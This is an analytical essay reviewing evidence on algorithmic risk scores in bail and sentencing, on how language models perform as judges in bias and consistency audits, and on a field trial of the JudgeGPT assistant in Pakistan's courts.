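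The score still did not reduce incarceration overall. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who were eligible for a score with those who were not, before and after the policy began. Low-risk offenders served less time, but high-risk offenders served more, and the changes cancelled out. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the score had helped judges lock up the more dangerous offenders. Judges also seemed to rely on the score less over time.

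Part of the explanation is that judges considered more than the risk of reoffending. The score rated young people as high-risk because they reoffend more often, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The policy raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that following the recommendations strictly would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young.

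A judge who releases a high-risk 19-year-old may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that prison would be worse. This leniency would count as a mistake in simulations that assume judges care only about preventing crime.

Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial gaps in sentencing across the state, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. But the gaps grew in the courts where the score had the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores there, and judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score.

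Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a larger study by Yi-Jen Ho, a management researcher, of over 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. The risk score's recommendations made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. But judges rejected these recommendations more often for Black offenders, who were 6% less likely to receive alternatives to incarceration than similar white offenders and served about a month longer. The recommendations also reduced the sentencing gap between men and women.

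Ho also found that 14% of low-risk offenders reoffended when the judge accepted the recommended alternative to incarceration, compared with 25.7% when the judge incarcerated them. Ho takes this as evidence that following the score reduces crime. But judges may have noticed signs of danger the score missed and jailed the people who were more likely to reoffend anyway. Stevenson and Doleac found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years among people near the cut-off, which favours this second explanation.

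Virginia's judges may also have had nowhere to send some low-risk offenders. A recommendation of drug treatment does little for a defendant whose county has no programme. *Judging Risk* found that only 42% of those eligible for an alternative sentence in 2016 received one.

### A recommendation without new information

Kentucky's experience shows that a recommendation can affect judges even if it gives them no new information. Before June 2011, pretrial staff told judges each defendant's risk level but made no recommendation. A new law then added a recommendation of release without money bail for every defendant who scored below a fixed threshold. The risk predictions stayed the same. High-risk defendants still received no recommendation, so they serve as a comparison group.

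In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) used this change to study 142,089 cases. The recommendation raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points, an increase of about half. Among people with no risk factors who faced only misdemeanour charges, it raised the share who avoided money bail by 14 to 15 points from 66%, even though judges hardly needed a score to know that these people were low-risk.

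Albright argues that the recommendation gave judges political cover. Kentucky elects its judges, and voters may blame a judge if a defendant they release commits a violent crime. If the legislature recommended the release, it shares the blame. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores may have similarly protected judges who wanted to be lenient in Virginia, where sentences for sex offenders fell on average even though the score could only authorise longer ones.

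In Kentucky, the recommendation increased release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the change, low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races had received similar treatment. If every judge had followed the recommendations exactly, differences in risk scores would have produced a racial gap of 3.3 points across all defendants, but the actual gap was 9.3 points.

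Albright found that differences in how judges responded to the recommendation explained 75% of the uneven effect. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to it. The policy could therefore have widened the racial gap even if no judge treated Black and white defendants differently in the same courtroom. The result would still be no fairer for a Black defendant in a county where judges ignored the recommendation.

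Albright's results look larger than those of Stevenson's earlier study, which found only a small and temporary rise in releases. Albright measured judges' bail decisions, while Stevenson measured actual releases. These can differ because some people pay money bail and go home, and others stay in jail for another reason after a judge orders their release. Albright's data also end in 2013. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes Stevenson's figures for Kentucky's non-rural areas, where the release rate fell from about 70% in January 2010 to 55% in January 2016.

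### Which overrides improve decisions

A judge who overrides a risk score can correct a mistake or introduce a new one. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city to try to find out which happens more often. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, for example, they estimated how many would have missed court or committed a new crime if the court had instead released the 70% with the lowest scores.

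On average, overrides made decisions worse, raising misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random, and 90% did worse than the algorithm. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness, which suggests that some people can use information a score leaves out.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for people who looked similar on paper. The two groups differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses, which are weak predictors of risk. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had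 been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges became more likely to jail low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. Far fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement.

These results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where the commissioners made fewer mistakes than the score. One reason may be that Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, while Dane County's score recommended cash bail for many more people than the commissioners did. Following the score would have led to more needless bail even if it ranked people by risk as well as the commissioners did. Courts should therefore check how well a score ranks people separately from how strict its threshold is.

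The sample was also small. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put it at 62 judges, so the best 10% is about six people. The method assumes that judges want only to prevent misconduct, as the law there requires. Angelova and colleagues tested this assumption by analyzing defendants of different ages and races separately, and found similar results.

In the RAND report *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (2024), Anwar, Engberg and colleagues compared judges who often followed release recommendations with judges who rarely did. The first group released more than three times as many defendants, but the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. The first group also had smaller racial gaps in detention. Anwar and colleagues conclude that courts could release more people without endangering the public if the second group followed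 the recommendations more often.

That conclusion holds only if the two groups of judges saw similar defendants, which needs careful checking because the area a judge represented helped predict compliance. It also seems hard to reconcile with Virginia, where racial gaps grew in the courts that the score influenced most. Following recommendations selectively can have the opposite effect from following all of them. A judge who follows the score more often than before will still widen the gap if they are lenient mainly towards white defendants.

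### Large samples and weaker designs

The largest study, *Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations*, covers over 650,000 federal cases. It reports that racial disparities in recommendations to detain people before trial fell by 75% between 2004 and 2024. There was a significant and lasting drop after 2011, when the federal system's own risk score appears to have come into full use.

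The timing is consistent with the score having helped, and structured advice may well have led officials to rely less on impressions. But the whole federal system adopted the score, and changes in prosecution, training or the mix of cases over two decades could also have contributed. The study measures what officials recommended to judges, so it does not show that racial gaps in actual detention fell by the same amount.

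Reviews that combine many studies have a similar problem. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Viljoen and colleagues (2019) pooled 22 observational studies and found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration. If courts would have jailed 50 out of every 100 people without a score, that ratio means they jailed about 39 with one. Reoffending also fell, with an odds ratio of 0.85. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the evidence as weak. Places often adopt a score as part of a wider effort to reduce jailing, as New York City did, so researchers who compare outcomes before and after can easily attribute the effects of the whole effort to the score.

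Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles and found little evidence that scores affected racial or ethnic groups differently. But they found few good studies, so their review is weak evidence that scores are harmless. An average across many places could hide a pattern like Kentucky's, where the effect varied by judge.

Laboratory experiments give more reason for concern. Green and Chen asked members of the public to predict defendants' behaviour. The algorithm's advice lowered false positive rates for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on predictions for high-risk defendants differed by race. The participants were not judges and nobody went to jail because of their answers, so the experiment does not show how large the effect would be in court. But it does show that people can respond to the same advice differently depending on a defendant's race, and the studies of Kentucky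 and Virginia found uneven responses among real judges.

### Why are the effects so small?

The scores may be too weak. In Dane County, people with high and low scores for missing court missed it at similar rates, and Griffin and colleagues consider this one of the two most likely reasons for the null result. In Virginia, even the best model Stevenson and Doleac could build explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. But a score can explain little about individuals and still sort groups usefully by risk, as Virginia's did. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the algorithm outperformed 90% of judges, so weak scores cannot be the explanation everywhere.

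Another possibility is that judges ignore good advice, and Pennsylvania is the clearest example. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) draws on interviews with 23 judges and other officials about a sentencing score the state introduced in 2020 to help judges find candidates for alternatives to prison. According to its author's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, judges routinely ignored the score and called it "useless" and "a waste of time", and some people did not know that their courts were supposed to use it. Dane County's commissioners were more receptive but still departed from a quarter of the recommendations they saw. However, reoffending showed no robust fall in Virginia even though judges there did change their sentences.

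Judges may also have already known most of the information in the scores. Dane County's commissioners made the recommended decision 70% of the time without seeing the recommendation, perhaps because they could read the same criminal records. Ho found that people whom judges jailed against advice later reoffended more often, which also fits this explanation. The overrides in Angelova and colleagues' city don't fit it, since most judges there would have done better by choosing at random. The explanation is also incomplete for Kentucky, where judges could tell that some defendants were low-risk but still demanded money from them until the legislature recommended otherwise.

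All three explanations assume that a better decision would have changed what defendants did. Griffin and colleagues doubt this, because they estimate that cash bail changes whether someone offends for only about 5% of people in Dane County. When commissioners saw a new-crime score of 5, they set cash bail for 13 more people in every 100. If 5% of those 13 changed their behaviour, the extra bail would prevent less than one offence per 100 people. On those figures, even a much better score might have had no visible effect on crime, although it could still have spared people needless bail.

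Poor prediction and the weak effect of bail seem to best explain the results in Dane County, while judges' neglect of the score seems to best explain those in Pennsylvania. In Virginia, much of the result came from judges disagreeing with the score's purpose, at least in cases involving young people. A court that wants better results from its score would need to know which of these problems it has, because training judges to trust a score that predicts poorly would make their decisions worse.

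### A trial that could decide

In a better trial, each judge would write down a forecast, such as a 30% chance that the defendant will miss court, before seeing the score and making a decision. Comparing the forecasts with the scores would show whether the scores gave judges information they didn't already have.

Courts could learn the most from cases where the risk score is low enough for release but the judge wants to detain the defendant. The court could release half of these defendants by lottery, perhaps excluding those accused of serious violence. Nobody would go to jail because of the lottery, since the judge had already decided to detain everyone in it. The behaviour of the released half would show whether the judge had been right to depart from the score.

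| Explanation | What the trial would find if it is right |
|---|---|
| The score is weak | People with high and low scores behave much alike after release |
| Judges ignore good advice | People released by lottery do about as well as those the judge and the score both wanted to release |
| Judges already know | The judge's forecasts are at least as accurate as the scores, and people released by lottery do clearly worse |
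| Detention changes little | The released half commits few more offences than the detained half over the whole follow-up period |

More than one row could be true. The judge's written reasons would help identify cases like the 19-year-old's, where the judge agrees with the risk score but has another aim.

A few hundred people would be enough to test the judges' overrides if those released by lottery reoffended at 26% and those whom everyone wanted to release at 14%, as in Ho's data. Detecting a fall in overall rearrests from 27% to 25% would take roughly 7,500 people in each group. The trial should also include dozens of judges and report each judge's results by race where numbers allow. Kentucky's gap came mostly from differences between judges, and an average for the whole court could hide such a gap.

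## Do language models treat like cases alike?

Researchers test whether a language model's legal decisions are consistent because they usually cannot check them against later events, as they can with a bail prediction. They change a detail that should make no legal difference and see whether the decision changes.

These tests have produced results that seem to conflict. In experiments that compared models with judges, the best models applied the law more reliably and varied less. But the largest audit found bias in nearly every model it examined.

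### A war crimes appeal

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn ran with 31 US federal judges. The judges read an appeal by a military commander convicted of helping an army that committed war crimes. The appeal depended on whether prosecutors had to prove that the commander "specifically directed" this help towards the crimes.

The experiment used a 2 × 2 design, independently varying the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was to produce four versions of the case. Some judges received an earlier decision that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported the conviction, while others received one that required it, which favoured reversal. The defendant either regretted the war's violence and later worked for reconciliation, or mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. A judge who followed only the law would respond to the precedent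 and ignore the defendant's character.

Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, each version 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences Posner and Saran report. The table includes 91 law students who had taken part in a later run of the original experiment.

| Version of the case | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
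| Precedent supports conviction, sympathetic defendant | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Precedent supports conviction, unsympathetic defendant | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Precedent favours reversal, sympathetic defendant | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Precedent favours reversal, unsympathetic defendant | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Overall, the judges upheld 93% of the unsympathetic defendants' convictions and only 56% of the sympathetic defendants'. GPT-4o showed no significant difference between the two groups. It also upheld more convictions when precedent supported them than when precedent favoured reversal, as it should have, while the judges did the opposite.

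The model still did not follow precedent consistently. It upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when precedent supported reversal, and the students did better. Posner and Saran suspect that it tended to uphold convictions because appeal courts usually do. The precedents were persuasive, not binding, so a judge could lawfully depart from them.

The evidence about the judges is thin. Only about eight judges saw each version, and most of the sympathy effect comes from the first row of the table. They had an hour to decide, and three wrote reasons that contradicted their own votes. GPT-4o's reasons never contradicted its decisions, but when Posner and Saran later reran the same 100 trials with settings meant to reproduce the original answers, 24 came out differently.

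### A car accident

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a newer model and a more ordinary dispute. It repeated an experiment by Klerman and Spamann in which 61 US federal judges decided which state's law applied to a car accident. A passenger had suffered $750,000 worth of pain, disfigurement and similar harm. Kansas law, as the case presented it, capped damages for such harm at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap.

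Some judges had to imagine sitting in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to imagine sitting in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to mean the state where the driver and the passenger lived. If the accident happened in Kansas and both lived in Nebraska, a Wyoming court should therefore award $250,000 and a South Dakota court $750,000. The experiment also varied where the accident happened and whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic, which made eight versions.

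The judges reached the legally correct result 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached it in all 200 runs, but other models' results varied widely.

| Decision-maker | Legally correct results |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| US federal judges | 52% |
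| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always chose the state where both people lived, which was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming. A model can therefore be perfectly consistent and still get half its cases wrong.

The judges seem to have disliked the limit on damages. The law called for it in 46% of their cases, but they applied it in only 31%. They resisted it whether or not the passenger was likeable, so sympathy for one party did not explain their departures from the law, which seem to reflect a view about justice.

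The judges were also probably wrong less often than the 52% implies. South Dakota's standard lets a court consider several connections to a state, and Posner and Saran think a judge could reasonably choose the place of the accident. One judge who did so noted that the car had been rented in Kansas and that the passenger was treated there. If the four versions set in each state count equally, the judges followed South Dakota's standard 45% of the time but Wyoming's clearer rule 77% of the time. I think the 23-point gap between GPT-5 and the judges in Wyoming is a better measure of the model's advantage than the overall 48-point gap.

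### Less spread in sentences

Sentencing tests consistency more finely, because a judge has to choose a number. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study from the University of Haifa, compared the sentences given by versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with those given by 123 retired judges in the same two fictional cases, one involving rape and the other violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were.

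The study uses that average as a rough stand-in for the correct sentence, which nobody knows. This makes it easy for a consistent model to look accurate. Suppose four judges choose 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. Their average is 7 years, and they differ from it by 2 years on average. A model that always chose 8 years would be only 1 year away, even if it ignored most of the evidence. The average will also be wrong if judges are generally too harsh or too lenient in rape cases.

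The lower spread is still a benefit, because a defendant's sentence would depend less on who decided the case. But two fictional cases can't show whether the model would give the same sentence to a man and a woman.

### An audit with 177,100 versions of real cases

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, tested this directly. They built a dataset called JudiFair from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and made 177,100 versions of the facts by changing one detail at a time. The details fall under 65 labels, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial. The researchers left out cases in which a detail mattered legally, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. They then asked 16 models to choose a sentence and measured three things:

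- Inconsistency is the share of cases in which the model's answer changes when a detail changes.
- Bias means that those changes tend to go in one direction, such as longer sentences for women.
- Imbalanced inaccuracy means that the model's sentences are further from the real ones for some groups than for others.

Suppose a court sentenced men and women to 60 months each. A model that gives the men 50 months and the women 70 is biased against women, but its errors are equally large for both groups. If it gives the men 60 and the women 80, it is again biased against women, but only their sentences are inaccurate. The third measure treats the original judges' sentences as correct, so it cannot detect a bias that the model shares with those judges.

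The main tests covered 15 of the models at a setting that keeps randomness low. When a detail of a case changed, the typical model gave a different answer about 17% of the time, with a range of 7.5% to 59% across models. To test for bias, Hu and colleagues counted how many of 96 possible changes had a statistically significant effect on sentence length. At their looser threshold, about ten would appear significant by chance. Fourteen of the 15 models had at least 19, and Microsoft's Phi 4 had 39. Fourteen also showed significant imbalanced inaccuracy.

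Most of the significant effects changed sentence length by 1% to 14%. Gemini Flash 1.5 gave women sentences about 11% longer than men's, while Qwen2.5 72B gave them sentences about 4% shorter. On a five-year sentence, that is nearly seven months more or nearly three months less. In Hu and colleagues' detailed results, at least six models were significantly harsher on women and only three were more lenient. This does not support their claim that models generally treated women more leniently, as human judges do.

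The effect of ethnicity also varied between models. Gemini Flash 1.5 gave defendants from ethnic minorities sentences about 12% shorter than those of Han Chinese defendants, but LFM 7B gave them sentences about 4% longer. A court would therefore have to test the particular model it planned to use, and retest it after every update, because no general correction for "AI bias" would work.

Some of the effects may come from how the researchers presented the details. LFM 7B's sentences were about 40% shorter when the researchers told it that the judge had no savings than when they told it that the judge had a million yuan. No real case file would mention the judge's savings, and a model may treat an odd detail as relevant because someone included it. The defendant's sex is a more realistic test, since courts normally record it.

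The models are also old, dating from January 2024 to January 2025, and most were small or medium-sized and lacked the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5 uses. Their sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average, so they would have been poor judges even without bias. Newer and larger models in the group were no less biased, and the more accurate ones tended to be more biased, perhaps because they had learned more from biased human sentences. It is unclear whether this holds for models released since then.

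### Other tests of irrelevant details

An experiment with over 140,000 prosecution memos found no significant racial bias but a default towards prosecuting. A tool with that default could treat racial groups alike and still be unfair to everyone whose case a careful prosecutor would have dropped.

In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) tested five models from 2025 for two human biases. These were the "virtuous victim" effect, in which people think better of a person's character because someone else has harmed that person, and the halo effect, in which prestige influences an unrelated judgment.

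The victim effect was at least as strong in the models as in people. The models rated a student's moral character on a nine-point scale, with or without the information that a classmate had broken her iPad. That information raised her rating by 0.5 points (DeepSeek V3.1) to 1.9 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash), compared with 0.5 points in an earlier study of people. In a trial where the only evidence is one person's word against another's, a model might rate the complainant as more believable just because the file describes her as a victim.

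The halo effect was generally weaker in the models than in people. In a discrimination case, ChatGPT 5 Thinking awarded about 1.6 times as much compensation against a prestigious company as against an ordinary one. Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded about three times as much, the same ratio as in the human benchmark. An expert witness's university made less difference to the models than to people. But DeepSeek V3.1 gave a doctor who stole from patients a sentence about a year longer than it gave a receptionist who did the same.

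This was a small study, with ten usable answers per version, and the human figures come from other experiments with different cases. Its most worrying result may be how much each model's own answers varied. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

### Why both sets of results can be true

A model can ignore the sympathetic defendant in one experiment and still respond to other irrelevant details. Part of the difference comes from the kind of answer the model has to give. The car accident case had two possible results, and the law pointed clearly to one of them, at least in Wyoming. If an irrelevant detail lowered a model's chance of choosing the correct state from 99.9% to 99.5%, two hundred runs would probably not reveal it. But if the same detail added 3% to every prison sentence, an audit of a thousand cases could easily detect it.

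The models also differ. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro got the perfect scores, but the JudiFair audit didn't test either of them. In the war crimes case, Gemini 3 Pro also showed no sympathy effect, but Llama 4 Scout showed one, as did GPT-4.1 at one of two settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on the sympathetic defendant at one setting. These results support trusting particular models with particular tasks more than trusting language models in general.

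The wording of the instructions can also change a model's answers. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges often consider sympathy and that it should too, the defendant's character still had no effect on its answers, but precedent stopped affecting them. When they asked it to assess the conviction as a legal scholar instead of as a judge, the defendant's character began to affect its answers. GPT-5 was more consistent, and followed the law in every run after they reworded the instructions for the car accident case.

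Language models can also give different answers to the same case. Posner and Saran cite a study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win a series of legal disputes. When the researchers repeated the questions word for word, some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of them. The disputes were hard, so a model may give consistent answers where the law is clear and nearly random ones where lawyers disagree.

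### The side with the better brief

In a real case, the two sides also describe the dispute differently. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) argues that a good judge must be open to persuasion, but only to a point. The right to a hearing is worth little if nothing a party says can change the result. But a judge who always agrees with the more skilful lawyer lets the lawyers decide the case.

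Suttle and Lillis's experiment uses 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge dissented in each, which suggests that competent lawyers could defend either answer. Language models of varying ability write arguments for each side, and other models decide the case after reading different pairs of arguments. The facts and the law stay the same, so if a model's decisions change consistently with the pairing, the arguments are responsible. Suttle and Lillis also reverse the order of the arguments and separately test whether legal content or style is more persuasive.

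Suppose a model finds for a tenant in 65 of 100 runs when her brief is better than her landlord's, and in 35 when it is worse. The side that can afford the better lawyer then gains 30 percentage points. Two tenants with identical claims would have very different chances if only one of them had the better brief, even though the model treats identical documents the same way.

A weak brief will probably hurt a party's chances most in close cases. Earlier research that Suttle and Lillis review found that models are easier to persuade on matters of judgment than on matters of fact, and that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade. If the law is clear, a good model may find the right answer despite a bad argument, as GPT-5 did when one side in the car accident case argued for the wrong law.

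Good lawyers sway human judges too, so the important comparison is how much they sway judges and models. A judge at a hearing can ask a tenant about a point her lawyer missed. A court could also let a model look for missing arguments, but the court would have to show them to both sides before deciding, because parties are entitled to answer the material used against them.

Lawyers could also exploit a model in a way they couldn't exploit a judge. If a court used a model that anyone could buy, a wealthy landlord's lawyers could run a hundred drafts of their brief through it and file the one that won most often.

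### Is strict rule-following justice?

To judge whether a language model treats like cases alike, we first have to decide which differences between cases matter. A strict rule treats a defendant who missed court because she was in hospital the same as one who left the state. A judge who cares about equity, meaning fairness in the individual case, might excuse the defendant who was in hospital.

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, decide cases where law and justice conflict. Their six experiments covered about 50,000 decisions. People tended to balance the rule against justice in the individual case, whereas the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice.

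Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference. They became somewhat less rigid when Katz and Zamir asked them to consider sympathy for a party or to predict what judges would decide, but they remained far more rigid than people. Because instructions can affect how a model decides, whoever writes them has a lot of power. A court official who changed "follow the law" to "reach a just result" could change the outcome of thousands of cases without changing any law.

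Formalists will see the models' behaviour as a strength. If a rule is too harsh on people in hospital, they would say, the legislature should add an exception that everyone can rely on. The war crimes experiment supports them. Remorse after a war has little to do with whether a commander's help met the legal definition of a crime, and a system in which remorse determines who goes to prison is hard to defend.

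The car accident case better supports the other side. The judges who avoided the limit on damages may have thought it unjust to compensate a badly injured person for only a third of her losses. Many senior judges have agreed. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such limits, including Kansas's in 2019. A model that followed every existing rule perfectly would not add to the pressure to change bad rules.

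Posner himself doubts that the models' formalism makes them better judges, partly because GPT-4o decided the war crimes case much as law students did. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which he asked whether the audience would want law students as judges. I don't find this argument convincing by itself, because students could be worse than judges at most of the job and still be better at ignoring a defendant's charm.

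Posner's point about training is stronger. Models learn from judicial opinions, which give what he calls the "official story" of how judges decide. None of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy in their reasons, although it seems to have affected their votes. A model trained on such opinions may learn how judges claim to decide without learning when or why they decide differently. Posner also doubts that a model's stated reasons produced its decision, but the same experiment raises that doubt about judges.

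He concludes that models might decide minor disputes where people agree that a rule should apply mechanically, if human judges can review the results. For close calls he wants a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it", which would leave the hospital patient's case with a judge.

### A test on real case files

Posner and Saran had good reasons to start with invented cases. The correct result in a real case is often uncertain, and the judgment may have been in the model's training data. Published cases are also a selective sample.

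A better test could use 1,000 case files from an ordinary housing or small claims court, including cases without a published opinion. All the cases would have been decided after the models' training ended. Researchers would make several versions of each file. One would change a party's name to suggest a different sex or ethnic group, and another would reword one side's arguments more clumsily without changing their legal content. Each model would decide every version in a separate session. Each judge would receive only one version of a file, chosen at random, because judges who saw two versions would notice the changes.

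Researchers should also run the models twice on the unaltered files. Suppose changing the names alters 40 of the 1,000 results. If 40 results also change when the files stay the same, the names probably didn't cause the changes. If only five do, the direction of the 40 changes matters. A split of 20 in each direction would suggest inconsistency, while 35 against one group and 5 in its favour would suggest bias. The clumsier versions of the files would show how much a weaker lawyer hurts a party's chances before a model and before a judge.

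Researchers could address Posner's doubts by picking out the cases where a judge and a model disagreed because one of them had followed the rule more strictly. A panel that included members of the public could then compare the two decisions blind, as in Volokh's test, but say which was more just rather than more persuasive. If the panel usually preferred the stricter decision, it would be hard to argue that judges' departures from the rules make justice fairer. If it usually preferred the departures, a court that replaced its judges with a formalist model would give up something people value.

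## Backlogs and decision quality when judges use AI assistants

Most courts that use language models leave the decision to a judge and give the model some of the reading, research and drafting. They mainly hope to reduce delay, which can itself be unjust. If an employer owes a worker £3,000 and the hearing is a year away, the worker may settle for £1,500 now because the rent is due. A defendant in jail awaiting trial can lose a job and a home before anyone decides whether they are guilty.

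Pakistan's courts had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024, 82% of them in the trial courts. The country has fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 people, compared with 30 in England and Wales. These figures come from *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), which reports the first large field experiment with a language model in a national court system. India had more than 56 million pending cases in June 2026, according to the blog post *Fifty-Seven Million Cases* (rawveg, 2026).

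### The Pakistan trial

The experiment tested JudgeGPT, a chatbot that the researchers built with Pakistan's judicial academy. When a judge types a question, the program searches 128,292 court rulings and 943 statutes for keywords and picks the ten best-matching passages. A model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family uses these passages to write an answer, with footnotes that open the source text so the judge can check whether a cited case exists and supports the point.

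The 1,559 judges who took part came from 118 district courts and made up about half of Pakistan's trial judges. All volunteered, and the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups.

| | JudgeGPT and targeted training | JudgeGPT and a general course | General course only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 1,197 | 180 | 182 |
| Average logins after 40 weeks | Nearly 60 | About 20 | No access |
| Average prompts after 40 weeks | More than 200 | Fewer than 50 | No access |

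Only about a quarter of the judges were familiar with language models beforehand. The targeted training was six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks. Instructors recommended JudgeGPT for editing and summarising, and warned that it was more likely to invent things when asked broad legal questions. The general course covered technology and law but did not teach judges to use JudgeGPT. Judges with the targeted training used JudgeGPT far more, and a larger share of their use was for the tasks instructors recommended.

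The effect on the backlog is less certain. Pakistan's court statistics count resolved cases by district, not by judge, and the latest figures were for 2024, before the two smaller groups started. Mehmood and colleagues therefore compared districts by the share of their judges in the first group to receive JudgeGPT and training, in March 2024. They estimate that a district with the median share, about 20%, resolved 1,848 more cases a year than it would have with no such judges. That is 6.3% of the average district's total.

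The lottery assigned each volunteer to a group, but it did not determine how many judges in each district volunteered. Districts with many volunteers may have been speeding up anyway, although their earlier caseloads were similar to those of other districts. The estimate also looks too large. It implies that an average district would resolve about 32% more cases if all its judges had JudgeGPT and the training, yet only about half of the registered users logged in during July 2024.

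There may be an error in the data too. The paper's summary statistics list a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges in a district, although no share can exceed 1. If such values entered the main analysis, a few districts could account for much of the result. The estimate stayed positive when the researchers left out any one region, and also when they used the logarithm of the number of trained judges, though that version was much less precise. JudgeGPT may well have helped judges resolve more cases, but the 6.3% figure is shaky. The researchers' estimate that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saved about $38.50 is shaky too, and it leaves out the labour of building and maintaining the tool.

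Based on how much judges used the tool, Mehmood and colleagues suggest that such gains may depend on training. The figures on resolved cases cannot show whether they do, because no group had JudgeGPT without the targeted training in 2024.

Even a reliable gain of 6.3% would shorten queues slowly. In a court that receives and resolves 1,000 cases a month and has 12,000 waiting, a new case waits about a year. If the court began to resolve 1,063 a month, the wait a year later would be about ten and a half months. If people using chatbots also increased total filings by 10%, the backlog would grow.

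### Did the decisions get worse?

Judges could have resolved more cases by deciding them carelessly, so Mehmood and colleagues looked at appeals and written opinions. Districts averaged about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases. The rate was slightly lower where more judges had JudgeGPT, but the difference could be due to chance. These appeals go to other judges within the trial courts, and it may take years to learn how often higher courts reverse the decisions. Appeal rates are also a weak measure of decision quality for poor litigants, who may accept a wrong decision because they cannot afford to challenge it.

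GPT-5-mini compared pairs of opinions written by the same judge before and after the courses. It rated the later opinion better 59% of the time for judges who had JudgeGPT and targeted training, and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who rated 90 of the pairs agreed with the model 71% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73%). But the analysis covers only 259 judges, and the result was not statistically significant in one of the paper's tests. The judges also submitted the opinions themselves as part of their course, so the opinions may not be typical of their work.

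More than half of the judges in the control group said they used generative AI at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever judges could find for themselves, rather than with no AI at all.

A language model also scored the opinions for bias against women and for appeals to Islamic authority beyond what the case required. JudgeGPT made no significant difference to either score, but the margin of error for the gender score includes both a rise and a fall of more than half the control group's average. The scores measure language, so a judge could write more neutrally about women and get a better score while ruling against them as often as before.

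The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about fairness between parties. It has no separate results for men and women, tenants and landlords, or people with and without lawyers. Its closest breakdown is between civil and criminal cases. The estimated increase was larger for criminal cases, though less certain, and the figures do not show how many of the extra cases ended in conviction.

### Asking the machine who should win

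In nearly 60% of the prompts in JudgeGPT's logs, judges asked for information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already settled the matter and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, judges delegated central parts of their job, such as choosing the result or writing the reasons from the bare facts. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

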